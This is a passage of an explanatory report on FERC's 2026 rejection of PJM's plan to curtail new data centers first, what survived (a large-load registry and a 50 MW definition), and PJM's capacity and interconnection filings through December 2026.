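In the passages Gayed quotes, FERC wrote that parts of the plan seemed to "place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", most of which were retail customers. It also objected that these parts would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". Sending the instruction through utilities did not solve this problem, because PJM would still have set the conditions that made a particular group of retail customers the first to be curtailed.

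As an example of the concern about discrimination, two identical data centers without their own power supplies could open next to each other in Virginia, one in May 2027 and the other in July 2027. PJM's rule would expose only the newer one to curtailment. PJM could answer that new data centers were causing nearly all of the growth in demand, but the older one would have contributed just as much to the shortage.

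PJM's staff had withdrawn compulsory cuts in June over an objection about jurisdiction, so PJM had ample warning when its board revived them. FERC ruled against the cuts about two and a half months after the board's decision. The ruling left the issue largely to the states, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary page, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

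PJM asked FERC to approve a permanent rule under FERC's ordinary powers over wholesale electricity. Wright had issued his emergency orders under a separate power, section 202(c), so FERC's decision does not show that those orders were unlawful. It remained unsettled whether section 202(c) extends to customers' own generators.

#### What survived

Gayed reported that FERC accepted the registry and the 50 MW definition of a large load, both effective October 12. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) also said FERC kept "two small pieces" of the plan. In *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, Breslin (2026) told viewers in Chicago, which is part of PJM's region, that the plan would still bring a big change in how the grid tracks its largest users.

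PJM had been trying since January to find out which customers had backup generators. If utilities report complete information to the registry, PJM will know much more about those generators before it next asks for a federal order. It will still need the utilities to say how much demand can switch to them in 15 minutes.

#### The position in December

On September 29, FERC accepted the main design of PJM's backup plan for buying extra capacity but suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, while it considered who should pay. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM had planned to start taking offers the next day and had to delay. By November the purchase looked likely to be much smaller. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM's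 revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

The smaller purchase would cover fewer new data centers, but lower forecasts mean fewer may need it. Both changes would affect how much load PJM had to curtail under any new version of its rule.

PJM's next major filing on large loads concerned how they connect to the grid. FERC (2026) had opened the case on June 18 by ordering regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose changes. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC also told them to consider new kinds of service for customers that could reduce their demand when the grid was strained.

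*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reported that five operators had submitted plans by mid-November. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reported that other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers' own capacity and clearer costs. A joint study could help PJM find out earlier whether a new data center and the plants meant to supply it would overload the same lines, but it would not by itself give PJM the authority to cut that data center's supply in an emergency.

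In early December 2026, PJM had a registry but no approved rule for curtailing new data centers ahead of other customers. FERC had left PJM free to file again. PJM had asked for a decision on the August plan within 60 days. If FERC approved a new version on a similar schedule, it could still take effect by June 1, 2027, as long as PJM filed it by early spring. States could also require new data centers to accept curtailment as a condition of retail service, without waiting for PJM.
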